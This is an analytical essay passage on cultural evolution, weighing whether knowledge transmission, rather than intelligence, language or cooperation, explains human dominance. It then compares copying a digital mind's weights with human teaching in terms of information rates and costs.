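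Henrich's best defence is that people probably used some of the bone tools to make cold-weather clothing. The lost skill would then be tailoring, which is much harder than sharpening a bone. But clothing rarely survives in the ground, so this is hard to check. The two sides even disagree about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the Tasmanians' accomplishments, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women swam alongside and pulled.

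In their 2016 reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left the Tasmanian question to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. That is probably wise. Tasmania suggests that an isolated population can go thousands of years without tools that its neighbours find useful, but the evidence that it lost them because it had too few learners is thin. The Polar Inuit's loss of tools is better documented, but an epidemic killed the people who knew how to make them, which could explain the loss however many learners there were.

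### Do larger groups have better tools?

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. They say that children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copy only their parents, or only the most common behaviour, a larger population does not become more skilled.

Henrich and colleagues reply that people do both, learning first from their parents and then from anyone who is clearly better. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. Henrich's original paper had considered a mixed population in which a share *p* of learners copy the best and the rest copy their parents. In such a population, change is slower, but the threshold stays the same.

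That result depends on children copying their parents without loss. If they copy their parents as imperfectly as they copy anyone else, the threshold rises by a factor of about 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of learners who copy the best performer. This is because the best performer in each generation will nearly always be someone who copied the best performer in the previous one. If half the learners copy the best performer, a skill of difficulty 7 would need about 1,200 learners instead of 616. So the objection is serious only if hardly anyone copies people other than their parents.

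Comparisons between real societies give Henrich less support. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two supported a link between larger populations and more complex culture, one in 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other in 45 small-scale food-producing societies. The other six did not, and in four of those, complexity was correlated only with measures of environmental risk. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had both more tools and more complex ones.

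So the support comes mostly from people who produce their food, although foragers were the first to spread across the world. Specialization could also explain the results among food producers, because larger societies have more specialists, who get better at a craft by practising it more. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the two supportive studies controlled for this.

Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies measured the wrong population. Foragers learn across group boundaries, so a group's census size is a poor guide to how many people share its knowledge. Their example is the bow, which reached prehistoric Texas from elsewhere in North America. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute until someone measures the pool of learners directly. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows another problem with using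 census counts. The effective size, a measure adapted from population genetics, can be far below the census size when many people copy one source or choose a behaviour based on how common it is.

A 2013 study of 366 male college students by Maxime Derex and his team linked larger groups to more complex and effective tools, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Nature reported it together with an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which larger groups also did better. However, Andersson and Read reanalysed Derex's data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi tested 80 participants on jigsaw puzzles and found an advantage for larger groups.

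The experiments make it plausible that group size can matter, but they involve small groups and short tasks, so they cannot show that group size explains changes over thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues claim that population size does not explain past changes. Mesoudi, who also signed the reply to them, calls this claim "surely too strong", but accepts that the tests have had mixed results.

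If numbers do matter, it is also unclear how much. In Henrich's formula the benefit grows with the logarithm of *N*, so going from 1,000 learners to 2,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that combine existing inventions into new ones, and finds that a small change in population size can have a disproportionately large effect on the number of cultural traits. Henrich's formula describes skill at one task, while the second model describes the size of a whole repertoire, so extra learners may add little to an established craft but a great deal to the range of things people can make.

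### Who pays for improvement?

Rogers's free riders are also a problem for cumulative culture, because improving a tool takes time and others can copy the result without doing the work. Miu, Rendell and colleagues studied this problem in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024), using a computer tournament with €25,000 in prizes. Entrants submitted 51 strategies for simulated individuals, or "agents", living in populations of 100. The agents had 100 possible behaviours. Most had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed from time to time.

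In every round, an agent could do one of four things: use a behaviour it knew, discover a new one at random, copy one that another agent was using, or refine one it already had. Agents earned rewards only by using a behaviour. Copying sometimes failed, but a successful copy included all earlier refinements. Each refinement added less than the one before, and a behaviour refined about ten times yielded a higher reward than the best unrefined one. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average, and those with higher average rewards had more offspring, who inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its share of the population in the last quarter of the simulation.

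The strategies first competed in pairs. The ten best in each version of the game then competed together, and the strongest of those went on to a final. Good strategies spent little time learning and mostly learned by copying. Refining did not generally benefit the strategy that did it, although all strategies did better in a population where others had refined. Miu and colleagues call this the "refinement paradox". In their statistical analysis of the first stage, the disadvantage of refining more often was small and uncertain, but strategies that refined did poorly on average, especially where behaviours were still unimproved.

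Yet the top four strategies all refined behaviours, though only under restricted conditions. Suppose an agent has a behaviour that earns 20 points a round and expects to live another 50 rounds. To make a refinement that adds 2 points a round, it gives up one round's earnings, or 20 points, and gains about 100. Once the behaviour earns 50 points a round and the next refinement would add only half a point, the agent would give up 50 points to gain 25. The winner, *farsightpolymorph*, stopped refining when it estimated that the behaviours around it were already highly refined. Refiners also needed to benefit from an improvement for long enough before their rivals copied it.

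The best strategy therefore changed as the population's knowledge improved. Agents that copied once and kept that behaviour for life lost to the clever refiners when refinement was low. When refinement was high, these agents could invade a population of refiners, because almost anything they copied was good. Unlike Rogers's copiers, they did not wipe out the benefit of copying, since a change in the environment altered a behaviour's basic payoff but left its refinements intact. That assumption is generous, because refinements to a harpoon, for example, may be worth little if the seals leave.

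Populations in the tournament also converged on a very small number of highly refined behaviours, and knowledge of the alternatives collapsed. This loss harmed the agents less than it would harm people, because the rules did not let agents combine behaviours. People can combine what they learn from others, so the best bow might take its shape from one maker and its plait from another.

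## Was transmission the main cause, or were intelligence, language and cooperation?

Models of cultural evolution show how copying can build up knowledge. But people could also reason, talk and work together better than other animals, and any of these abilities might be the main cause of human dominance. Researchers have argued most about intelligence. Some think people adapt to new places mainly by working out solutions, which they then share, while others think people mostly rely on solutions that nobody ever worked out in full.

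### Living by reasoning

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought that it could not explain human intelligence. He argued that a forager needed a brain only slightly larger than a gorilla's, yet had one nearly equal to a philosopher's. Steven Pinker replies in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that foragers benefit greatly from intelligence.

A niche is the role that a species plays in its ecosystem. John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the term "cognitive niche" in 1987 for a way of life based on cause-and-effect reasoning and cooperation. Apart from fruit, almost everything animals eat is part of an organism that evolves defences against being eaten, such as speed, armour or poison. Other animals take many generations to overcome these defences, by evolving better weapons or livers that can break down the poison. People can overcome them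 within a lifetime, by building a trap or soaking the poison out of a root, and the plants and animals they eat can respond only by evolving. Prehistoric people probably drove many large animals extinct when they entered new ecosystems, as we would expect from this account.

Pinker illustrates the reasoning with an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon saw among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Armadillos live several feet underground, in burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognised an active burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burned crust from old termite nests at its mouth, which made heavy smoke, and sealed the other entrances when smoke came out of them. They then listened at the ground for the animal and dug, but missed it several times. One man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others listened for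 the knot and marked the spot. He laid the vine along the ground to show how far the burrow ran, and they found the armadillo on their next dig.

Some of this knowledge came from earlier generations, and the hunters improvised the rest. The trick with the vine looks improvised, though we can't tell from one hunt whether the man had seen someone else do it.

Pinker also gives sharing an important role. Someone who teaches a neighbour to fish still knows how to fish, so people give up unusually little when they share knowledge, and language makes sharing it even easier. That makes know-how a good thing to trade for favours, which encourages cooperation. Cooperation gives people a reason to tell each other useful things. Know-how, language and cooperation therefore each make the other two more valuable, and he thinks they evolved together.

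In Pinker's account of the cognitive niche, cultural transmission mainly spreads what somebody has figured out. He sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind, beyond what we ordinarily call history.

### Techniques that their users cannot explain

Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. They deny that these abilities are enough to explain human dominance, because Franklin's sailors and the Polar Inuit had human intelligence and still could not produce the techniques they needed. They also argue that easy sharing of knowledge would not by itself make a population better adapted, for the reason Rogers found. They call their own view the "cultural niche".

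The two views imply different things about what people know. If reasoning produced a technology, some of its users should understand why it works and teach that along with the technique. If generations of copying and selection produced it, users may not know why it has certain features, and learners should copy first and experiment only a little.

Boyd and colleagues report that children in the societies anthropologists have studied learn mostly by watching older people, who discourage questions and rarely explain causes. They also discuss the use of chilli peppers in meat dishes in the Americas. Chillies contain capsaicin, a chemical that evolved to keep mammals away, and infants dislike them, so someone who reasoned from the taste alone would have left them out. But chillies probably protected people from microbes in food, and people learned to enjoy the burning from others who enjoyed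 it, without knowing about the microbes.

Bows are a better test, because a bow-maker has to trade one property against another. Researchers interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, and compared their beliefs about these trade-offs with engineers' findings. *Is causal inference the secret of our success?* (2021), a commentary on the study, says the results suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. Reasoning could still have played a large part, since a bow-maker who understands half the trade-offs can improve a bow deliberately.

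Understanding should also help when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works do well while the situation stays the same, but may be stuck if the usual material runs out or the tool has to do a new job. People kept meeting new conditions as they spread across the world, so this matters for explaining human range. Still, they could also have adapted their tools, only more slowly, by trying small changes and copying whoever did best. Field examples cannot easily separate the two processes, so psychologists have tried to do it in the laboratory.

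### Can a tool improve when its makers don't understand it?

Maxime Derex's team built a wheel that rolls down a one-metre track. Each of its four spokes holds a weight, and participants try to make the wheel faster by moving the weights. Placing them close to the axle makes the wheel easier to spin, and placing them unevenly can give it a better start if the heavy part begins in the right position.

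The team arranged French students in chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Across 14 chains, average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, closing roughly 70 per cent of the gap to the maximum of about 154. The average score on the prediction test was 4.6 out of 10 at the start of the chains and 4.5 at the end.

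Students in another 14 chains also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. Most theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, because they mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory and so saw little evidence about anything else.

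A team in Lyon repeated the experiment with a longer test of 24 questions. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that, unlike in the original experiment, participants' understanding improved along with the wheel. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 people. Wheels got faster again. Scores on the ten-pair test rose slightly but were unrelated to wheel speed. However, the written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. In the fifth generation the theories got worse, probably because the writers knew that nobody would read them.

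Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test of understanding was flawed because participants practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. This is a fair criticism of the claim that understanding did not improve, but it is weaker evidence that understanding made the wheels faster. Theories and wheels both improved along the chains, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Every group in Gothenburg also passed on theories, so there was no comparison group. Derex's team had compared chains with and without theories and found no gain in speed from passing them on. The safest reading is that a chain of people can improve a device well beyond what they can explain, while using some reasoning to do so. Even in the first experiment, students did not place the weights at random.

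Copying may use technical reasoning too. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others*, a brain-imaging study, found that areas involved in technical reasoning are active when people watch others make tools or teach toolmaking. If so, reasoning and copying partly overlap as explanations, because someone who watches a bow-maker has to work out which movements shape the bow.

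The wheel experiments also cannot test for invention, as Högberg and colleagues point out. Participants could slide four weights along four spokes, but they could not add a fifth spoke or grease the axle, and someone else had invented the wheel. The results therefore support the cultural niche as an explanation of how people perfect a bow, but provide little evidence about how anyone made the first one.

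### What other animals can learn from each other

In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues gave a set of tests to 105 young children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the children did better only at social learning. If intelligence were the main difference between humans and other apes, the children should have done better at most kinds of problem. Tomasello concluded that humans have a special kind of intelligence rather than more intelligence in general.

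The result supports the cultural niche, but the children's age is a major limitation. They were about two and a half years old, and at that age they may reason about objects no better than an adult chimpanzee. The study shows that a skill for learning from others appears early, before any large advantage in physical reasoning. It cannot show how much the reasoning of adults, who invented tools such as the harpoon, contributed to human success.

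Other animals are also better social learners than many researchers expected. In 2011 Boyd and colleagues wrote that the traditions of other species always consist of things individuals can learn alone, or of a few elements that several individuals have learned. Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether animals can go further. In one, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a puzzle box that took two steps to open, with no reward after the first. Bees left alone with the box failed to open it, and the experimenters could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. But about a third of the untrained bees that watched the demonstrators learned both steps without that extra reward.

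Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 chimpanzees in two groups. In three months, no chimpanzee worked out how to operate a puzzle box, although they had everything they needed. After the experimenters taught one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned the skill. Bees and chimpanzees can therefore learn from others what they have failed to invent. But people supplied the solution in both experiments, so the results show that the animals could spread a difficult skill, not that they would build one up themselves.

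### A culture that does not have to stop

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude that neither the accumulation of changes nor their high-fidelity transmission is likely to explain what is special about human culture. Theories of human dominance increasingly rest on these two features, but Morgan and Feldman found both outside humans. They compared human culture with animal culture and with two other ways in which animals inherit things: epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on changes in how genes work without changing the genes' sequence, and parental effects, in which a parent's condition or behaviour shapes its offspring.

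Leafcutter ants are one of Morgan's examples in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). A new queen starts her colony's garden with a mouthful of her mother's fungus. Ants have done this for millions of years, and their fungus is now genetically different from the wild kind. Humpback whales change their songs, spread them between groups and make them more complex over time. Bighorn sheep may be another case. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that when people moved sheep into areas that had lost their herds, the newcomers did not migrate at first. Over decades, their migrations grew longer and they got better at reaching fresh grass. The review calls such evidence of accumulation in animals tentative.

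These systems eventually stop developing, whereas human culture seems able to continue indefinitely, a property Morgan and Feldman call open-endedness. Morgan suggests that it comes from an ability to plan in nested steps. For example, making porridge for children involves getting out the pots, combining the ingredients, cooking and serving, and each of these contains smaller steps that have to happen in order. An animal that cannot hold such a plan in mind can only refine short routines until it runs out of ways to improve them.

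The Conversation gives a hypothetical case in which chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones learn from one another to choose better stones, until they reach the limit of what a hand-held stone can do. Tying the stone to a stick would take them past that limit, and would also suggest handles for cutting and throwing tools. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, similarly distinguishes between improving the use of known natural effects and bringing in new ones, such as leverage in this example. He thinks the second process makes cumulative culture open-ended, though his own wheel experiment tested only the first.

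Some researchers dispute the evidence from animals. *The transition from animal to human culture* holds that animal traditions may spread and persist but generally do not improve or become more complex. If that is right, the case against a theory based on fidelity is stronger. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years, and some groups of swamp sparrows seem to have kept the same song syllables for centuries. If traditions can last that long without improving, reliable transmission is not enough for cumulative culture.

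A better defence of fidelity is that small differences in how accurately a species copies can matter. In Henrich's model, a population of a given size can improve one skill but lose another that is slightly harder to copy. Humans might copy just well enough to cross such a threshold where chimpanzees do not, so fidelity could be part of the explanation even though other animals also copy accurately. But fungus-growing ants crossed any such threshold millions of years ago and have not moved beyond growing fungus. Copying well enough lets a population keep its improvements, but the population also needs a continuing supply of new ones.

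A small calculation shows how these two requirements differ. Suppose that *K* is the best a tradition can become using the kinds of step its members can think of, and *x* is how good it is now. Each generation closes a share *g* of the gap between *x* and *K*, and copying errors destroy a share *d* of *x*. The tradition stops improving when gains equal losses:

*g*(*K* − *x*) = *dx*, so *x* = *gK*/(*g* + *d*).

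If *g* and *d* are both 10 per cent, the tradition levels off at half of *K*. Reducing copying errors (*d*) to 1 per cent raises that to 91 per cent of *K*, and perfect copying raises it to *K*, the most that better copying can achieve. Doubling *K* doubles the final level, however accurate the copying is.

This undermines the simplest version of the argument about digital minds, which is that people got ahead by copying accurately and that software, which copies exactly, will get further ahead. Exact copying would bring a group of digital minds to the limit of what they can think of and keep them there. To keep advancing, they would have to find new kinds of solution, which depends on their abilities and what they have to work with.

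Open-endedness does not yet explain much. According to The Conversation, researchers do not know how to measure it, what produces it or whether it has limits. Without knowing its cause, saying that human culture keeps going because it is open-ended comes close to repeating the observation. Morgan's hypothesis about nested plans offers a cause, but it attributes open-endedness partly to intelligence.

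### Language and the division of labour

Language is the most obvious possible cause of open-endedness, since it lets people combine familiar words to describe things that have never happened. Pinker estimates that with about ten choices at each point in a sentence, a typical English speaker can produce or understand at least 10²⁰ different sentences. Speakers can use these sentences to report an event, explain how to do something, or propose a bargain with conditions.

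*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory studies, reports that groups are more likely to build on earlier solutions when they can use teaching or language. When a woman explains how to sew a waterproof seam, language is her means of transmitting knowledge. Language is a separate cause only when it does something else, as when the armadillo hunters told one another where to dig.

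Cooperation overlaps less with transmission. Boyd and colleagues describe Inuit hunters working in teams because each seal keeps several breathing holes and the hunters need to watch as many as possible. A lone hunter who knew the method perfectly would have caught fewer seals. People also divide up knowledge. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* (Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Central African foragers have specialist elephant hunters, and healers who treat only infants. Chimpanzees specialise little. At Bossou, in Guinea, almost all of them crack nuts, and at a site in Tanzania over half the adults fish for ants. Nobody has found chimpanzees regularly exchanging products or skills, or splitting a task so that each does the step it knows best.

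Vinicius and colleagues used a simulation to study how specialisation and transmission affect each other. It had 300 individuals in 15 groups, with tools from four different lines. In each round, individuals met in pairs and tried to combine one tool from each into a better one. Small improvements within a line raised a tool's value by 5 per cent, and combining the most refined tools of two lines doubled it and began a new stage. The researchers varied two things: whether a pair's discovery could spread to family and other group members, and whether each individual could remember any number of tools or only eight. After 150 rounds, the most advanced tools had reached these stages:

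| | Discovery stays with the pair | Discovery can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | 3 | 8 |
| Eight tools at most | 5 | 12 |

Limited memory helped because individuals dropped their least valuable tools and so brought better ones to the next meeting. It also made them differ more from one another. This dropping rule favours limited memory, since real people do not always lose their least useful knowledge first. More importantly, sharing added five stages when memory was unlimited and seven when it was limited, so the value of transmission in this model depends on how the population organises its knowledge.

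Intelligence, language and cooperation may also have depended on cultural transmission over evolutionary time. Vinicius and colleagues think the division of labour arose because cumulative culture grew too large for one person to master. *The origins of human cumulative culture* extends the idea to intelligence and possibly to language. It proposes that foragers who depended on shared knowledge came under strong selection for minds that could handle it. On this account, advanced human abilities resulted from cumulative culture before they began to contribute to it.

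The timing is consistent with such feedback. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed what kind of transmission would have been needed to sustain each of 103 practices and kinds of object that appeared in the human lineage over the last 3.3 million years. They conclude that people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and some speech, at least 600,000 years ago, and that the crucial period for modern language was between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. New practices and more complex ways of transmitting them appeared together, with no sign that one was complete before the other began.

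If these dates are right, modern language came well before people spread from Africa across the world. Language may have been necessary for the expansion, but something else must explain why it took at least another 40,000 years. The dates are also indirect, because nobody can observe how people taught one another 600,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico infer the teaching from how difficult modern archaeologists judge the practice to be, and they acknowledge that this judgement may be biased. Some of the link they find also comes from the method itself, because a more complex object will usually seem to need more complex teaching.

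Manvir Singh and colleagues argued in 2021 that the emphasis on social learning has distracted researchers from the many other mechanisms that shape culture, from processes in the brain to the structure of populations. The evidence on memory, planning and specialisation supports this. Social learning is part of every account of cumulative culture, but it does not by itself determine what accumulates or how much.

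### What could "mainly" mean?

When causes multiply each other's effects, there may be no fact about which contributed most. In a simple model, a species' success is the product of its scores for reasoning, transmission and cooperation. If apes score 1 on each, their total is 1. If humans score 2 for reasoning, 3 for transmission and 2 for cooperation, their total is 12. If transmission improves first, it raises the total from 1 to 3, which is 18 per cent of the gain of 11. If it improves last, it raises the total from 4 to 12, which is 73 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the three abilities probably grew together, so neither order describes what happened.

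"Mainly" could instead mean that transmission was necessary, and the Arctic cases are good evidence that it was. But reasoning and cooperation were necessary too. A hunter has to judge whether the ice will hold him, and a group living in a snow house will not survive the winter if its members refuse to share food. Since several causes were equally necessary, being necessary does not make transmission the main one.

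Transmitting knowledge well is not sufficient for a species to dominate. Leafcutter ants and swamp sparrows transmit things reliably for very long periods, and neither has come to dominate. The claim that transmission was the main cause is therefore false if it means that transmission was sufficient, although that reading would help the argument about digital minds most.

Or it could mean that transmission is what separates humans from other apes. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, describe the ape ancestor of humans as already highly intelligent, but only moderately social and moderately dependent on culture for its tools. If they are right, dependence on culture had more room to grow than intelligence did. The tests on toddlers support the same conclusion. But humans also differ from apes in language, in the division of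 labour and probably in the length of the plans they can follow, and no study has separated these from transmission. The comparison with apes supports calling transmission one of the main differences.

Calling transmission the main cause is justified only when comparing groups of people. The Netsilik and Franklin's sailors had much the same brains, and both could talk and cooperate, but they had inherited very different knowledge from earlier generations. The same is true of people today and people 50,000 years ago, as far as anyone can tell. When intelligence, language and cooperation are already present and roughly equal, inherited knowledge accounts for most of the difference in what people can do.

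Step 1 of the argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Transmission was necessary for human dominance, and it made most of the difference once people could already reason, talk and cooperate. The value of better transmission to digital minds would likewise depend on their other abilities. Perfect copying might help them a great deal if they could find new kinds of solution and work together, but it would help little if they could do neither.

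## How does copying or restoring a digital mind compare with teaching a person?

The best-known argument that digital minds could transmit knowledge vastly better than people comes from Geoffrey Hinton. Chips of the same design carry out an instruction in exactly the same way, so a network's weights work equally well on any of them. Hinton notes that this requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. A brain uses very little power because it exploits the quirks of its own cells, but what it learns then fits only those cells. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that seeing every connection strength in someone else's brain would not help him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and have different connections.

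Hinton calls digital computation immortal because anyone who has stored a network's weights can run it again on new machines, even if a fire destroys every machine that was running it. He calls the brain's kind of computation mortal. A brain's knowledge can reach another brain only if the second learns to imitate what the first does, and he describes this sort of education as "slow and painful".

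He exaggerates when he says that all of a person's knowledge dies with them, since whatever they taught or wrote down survives. Only what nobody else learned is lost, but that can be a great deal. The Polar Inuit could no longer make kayaks after an epidemic killed the people who knew how. An epidemic would not harm a stored file, but the file would be useless unless somebody also kept the program that runs it and could build a suitable machine.

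### How much information is in a sentence?

Hinton told his interviewer that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits and that two people talking are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they share what they have learned, according to a podcast remark quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. In the June interview, he concluded that digital minds are billions of times better than people at sharing information. The figure is "millions of times" in the abstract of a lecture he gave the same month, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page.

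Hinton's figure of 100 bits is reasonable for a fairly long sentence. More surprising words carry more information. If a listener would have given a word a probability *p*, it carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a one-in-sixteen chance carries 4 bits. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate the probability of each word in a large collection of recorded English conversations, given roughly the previous half-minute of talk. The average was 4.04 bits a word and 13.2 bits a second. At those rates, a 100-bit sentence would have about 25 words and take seven or eight seconds to say.

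An often-quoted estimate for speech, roughly 39 bits a second, is three times higher than Bergey and DeDeo's. Christophe Coupé and colleagues recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) explains that languages with faster speech carry less information per syllable, so all of them come out at about the same rate. But Coupé's team judged how predictable a syllable was from only the one before it. A listener who has followed the whole conversation can predict much more, so Bergey and DeDeo's figure is lower and is the better estimate of what a listener learns from ordinary talk.

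In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and found that most human activities run at about 10 bits a second, within a factor of a few. Even people who train to absorb information quickly are not much faster. A deck of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so memorising its order takes about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder did it in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second.

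The main limit on how fast people can teach is how fast their brains process information, rather than how fast they speak. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded from memory. In one record attempt the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor took in about 12 bits a second, before making any moves. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that a brain implant would not let its owner communicate much faster than by telephone. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a 2026 paper on such implants, also warns that a better connection may not help people form their next thought any faster. If that is right, a better channel alone cannot make human teaching as fast as copying a file.

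Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the figure of 10 bits a second. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the neurons in the nervous system. An apprentice learning to sew a waterproof seam, for example, may be absorbing far more than 10 bits a second through the fingers. But most of that information comes from the apprentice's own practice, and the teacher cannot supply it any faster by talking.

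### Why the comparison in bits misleads

Developers often store each weight in a neural network as a 16-bit number. At that size, a network with a trillion weights fills a file of 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. The table shows how long it would take to pass on that many bits at various speeds.

| Channel | Bits a second | Time for 16 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 10 | 51,000 years |
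| Conversation, allowing for context | 13.2 | 38,000 years |
| Speech, judged one syllable at a time | 39 | 13,000 years |
| Home internet connection | 100 million | just under 2 days |
| Fast link in a data centre | 100 billion | under 3 minutes |

The home connection is 10 million times as fast as 10 bits a second, and the data-centre link is 10 billion times as fast. Hinton's "millions" and "billions" are therefore both defensible, depending on which connection is used.

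The two sides of the comparison count different things. The human rates include only information that affects the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* explains, pressing a different key counts when someone types, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The 16 trillion bits include every digit of every weight, whether or not it affects what the network does. Counting speech the same way would mean counting the sound itself. A standard digital phone line carries 64,000 bits a second, and at that rate the file would take about eight years to send.

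The number of connections in a network is also a poor guide to how much it knows. Hinton says that a person has about 100 trillion connections and that a model with a trillion knows thousands of times more. Zheng and Meister estimate that a brain's connections could store about 50 terabytes. Yet someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, under a ten-thousandth of that capacity. They accept that unconscious learning might bypass this limit, but know of no convincing account of how.

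Most of what copies send each other is not new to the receiver either. Suppose two identical copies each have a trillion 16-bit weights, and one of them studies a book of 100,000 words. At Zheng and Meister's rate of one bit a letter and five letters a word, the book contains about 500,000 bits. If the first copy then sends the second its complete weights, it sends 32 million times as much information as the book contains. Sending the weights is still useful because it spares the second copy the work of studying the book.

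A computer can download a book in a second, but a person then needs six or seven hours to read it and perhaps years to become good at what it describes. Faster delivery has not shortened those years much. Copying a trained network's weights to another digital mind avoids them, at least when the receiver is the same kind of network.

Counting bits also understates how useful a sentence can be, because a sentence draws on what the hearer already knows. Bergey and DeDeo give the example of the word "protein", which is rare in general but hardly surprising at the end of a sentence about eating more fish because it is healthy. More than a tenth of the words in their recordings carried less than half a bit. A few unsurprising words can still be very useful. The Greenland hunters who discovered by accident that a kayak keel works better below the waterline could have told any other kayak maker in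 a dozen words, or about 50 bits. That would have been enough because the listener already had a kayak and knew how to build and steer one.

Books weaken the contrast further, since one author can reach millions of people. If a million people read the 100,000-word book, they take in a total of 500 billion bits, about half of Hinton's trillion. Every reader receives the same 500,000 bits, just as a million digital copies might all receive the same file. Humans have therefore been able to broadcast information easily for centuries, though they still can't broadcast the ability that comes from years of study.

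A fairer measure is the time until the learner can do the work. Sotala estimates that this takes a person two to three decades from birth, depending on the job. Two decades is about 4,000 times as long as the 2-terabyte file takes to transfer over the home connection, and about 4 million times as long as it takes over the data-centre link. The advantage of copying is largest when the alternative is raising a new worker from birth, and smaller when an experienced adult needs only one more skill.

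### What one more copy costs

With people, each generation pays for education again. Sotala cites a 2010 estimate that raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. With a digital mind, the developer pays for training once and can then spread the cost over every copy. If *T* is the cost of training, *n* the number of copies, *c* the cost of copying the file and *h* what it costs to run one copy over its working life, each copy costs

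*T*/*n* + *c* + *h*.

Suppose training costs $1 billion. With 4,000 to 4,600 copies, each copy's share of that cost equals the cost of raising a child. With a million copies, the share is $1,000. The cost of copying, *c*, is too small to matter, since it covers only storage and a few minutes or hours of network use.

The running cost, *h*, does not shrink in the same way, because every copy needs hardware for as long as it works. A computer has to hold the weights in fast memory to use them. If a chip has 200 gigabytes of such memory, the 2-terabyte network needs ten chips. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, the ten cost about $350,000 a year, which is more than it costs to raise a child to 18. These are round, illustrative numbers, but a digital mind with its own hardware can be expensive to run even if its file is cheap to copy.

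Sharing the hardware makes each instance much cheaper to run. One set of weights in memory can serve many conversations at once, so if 100 instances share the ten chips, each costs about $3,500 a year. This figure leaves out the memory that each conversation also takes up. Sharing reduces the power used per instance too. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, one instance alone uses about 500 times as much power as a human brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts. When 100 instances share the chips, each uses about five times as much power as a brain.

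Instances can share chips in this way only while they use the same weights. If a hundred copies each learn something different and store it in their weights, they may need a hundred sets of chips, unless the differences are small enough for the developer to store separately. Copies are therefore cheapest to run when they are alike, but they also have the least to teach one another then.

The comparison also depends on how long a copy stays useful. A person may use an education for 40 years. If a developer replaces a model after one year and trains the next from scratch, the first model's copies have only that year to do enough work to justify its training. *T* also excludes most of the resources people used to produce the text the model trained on.

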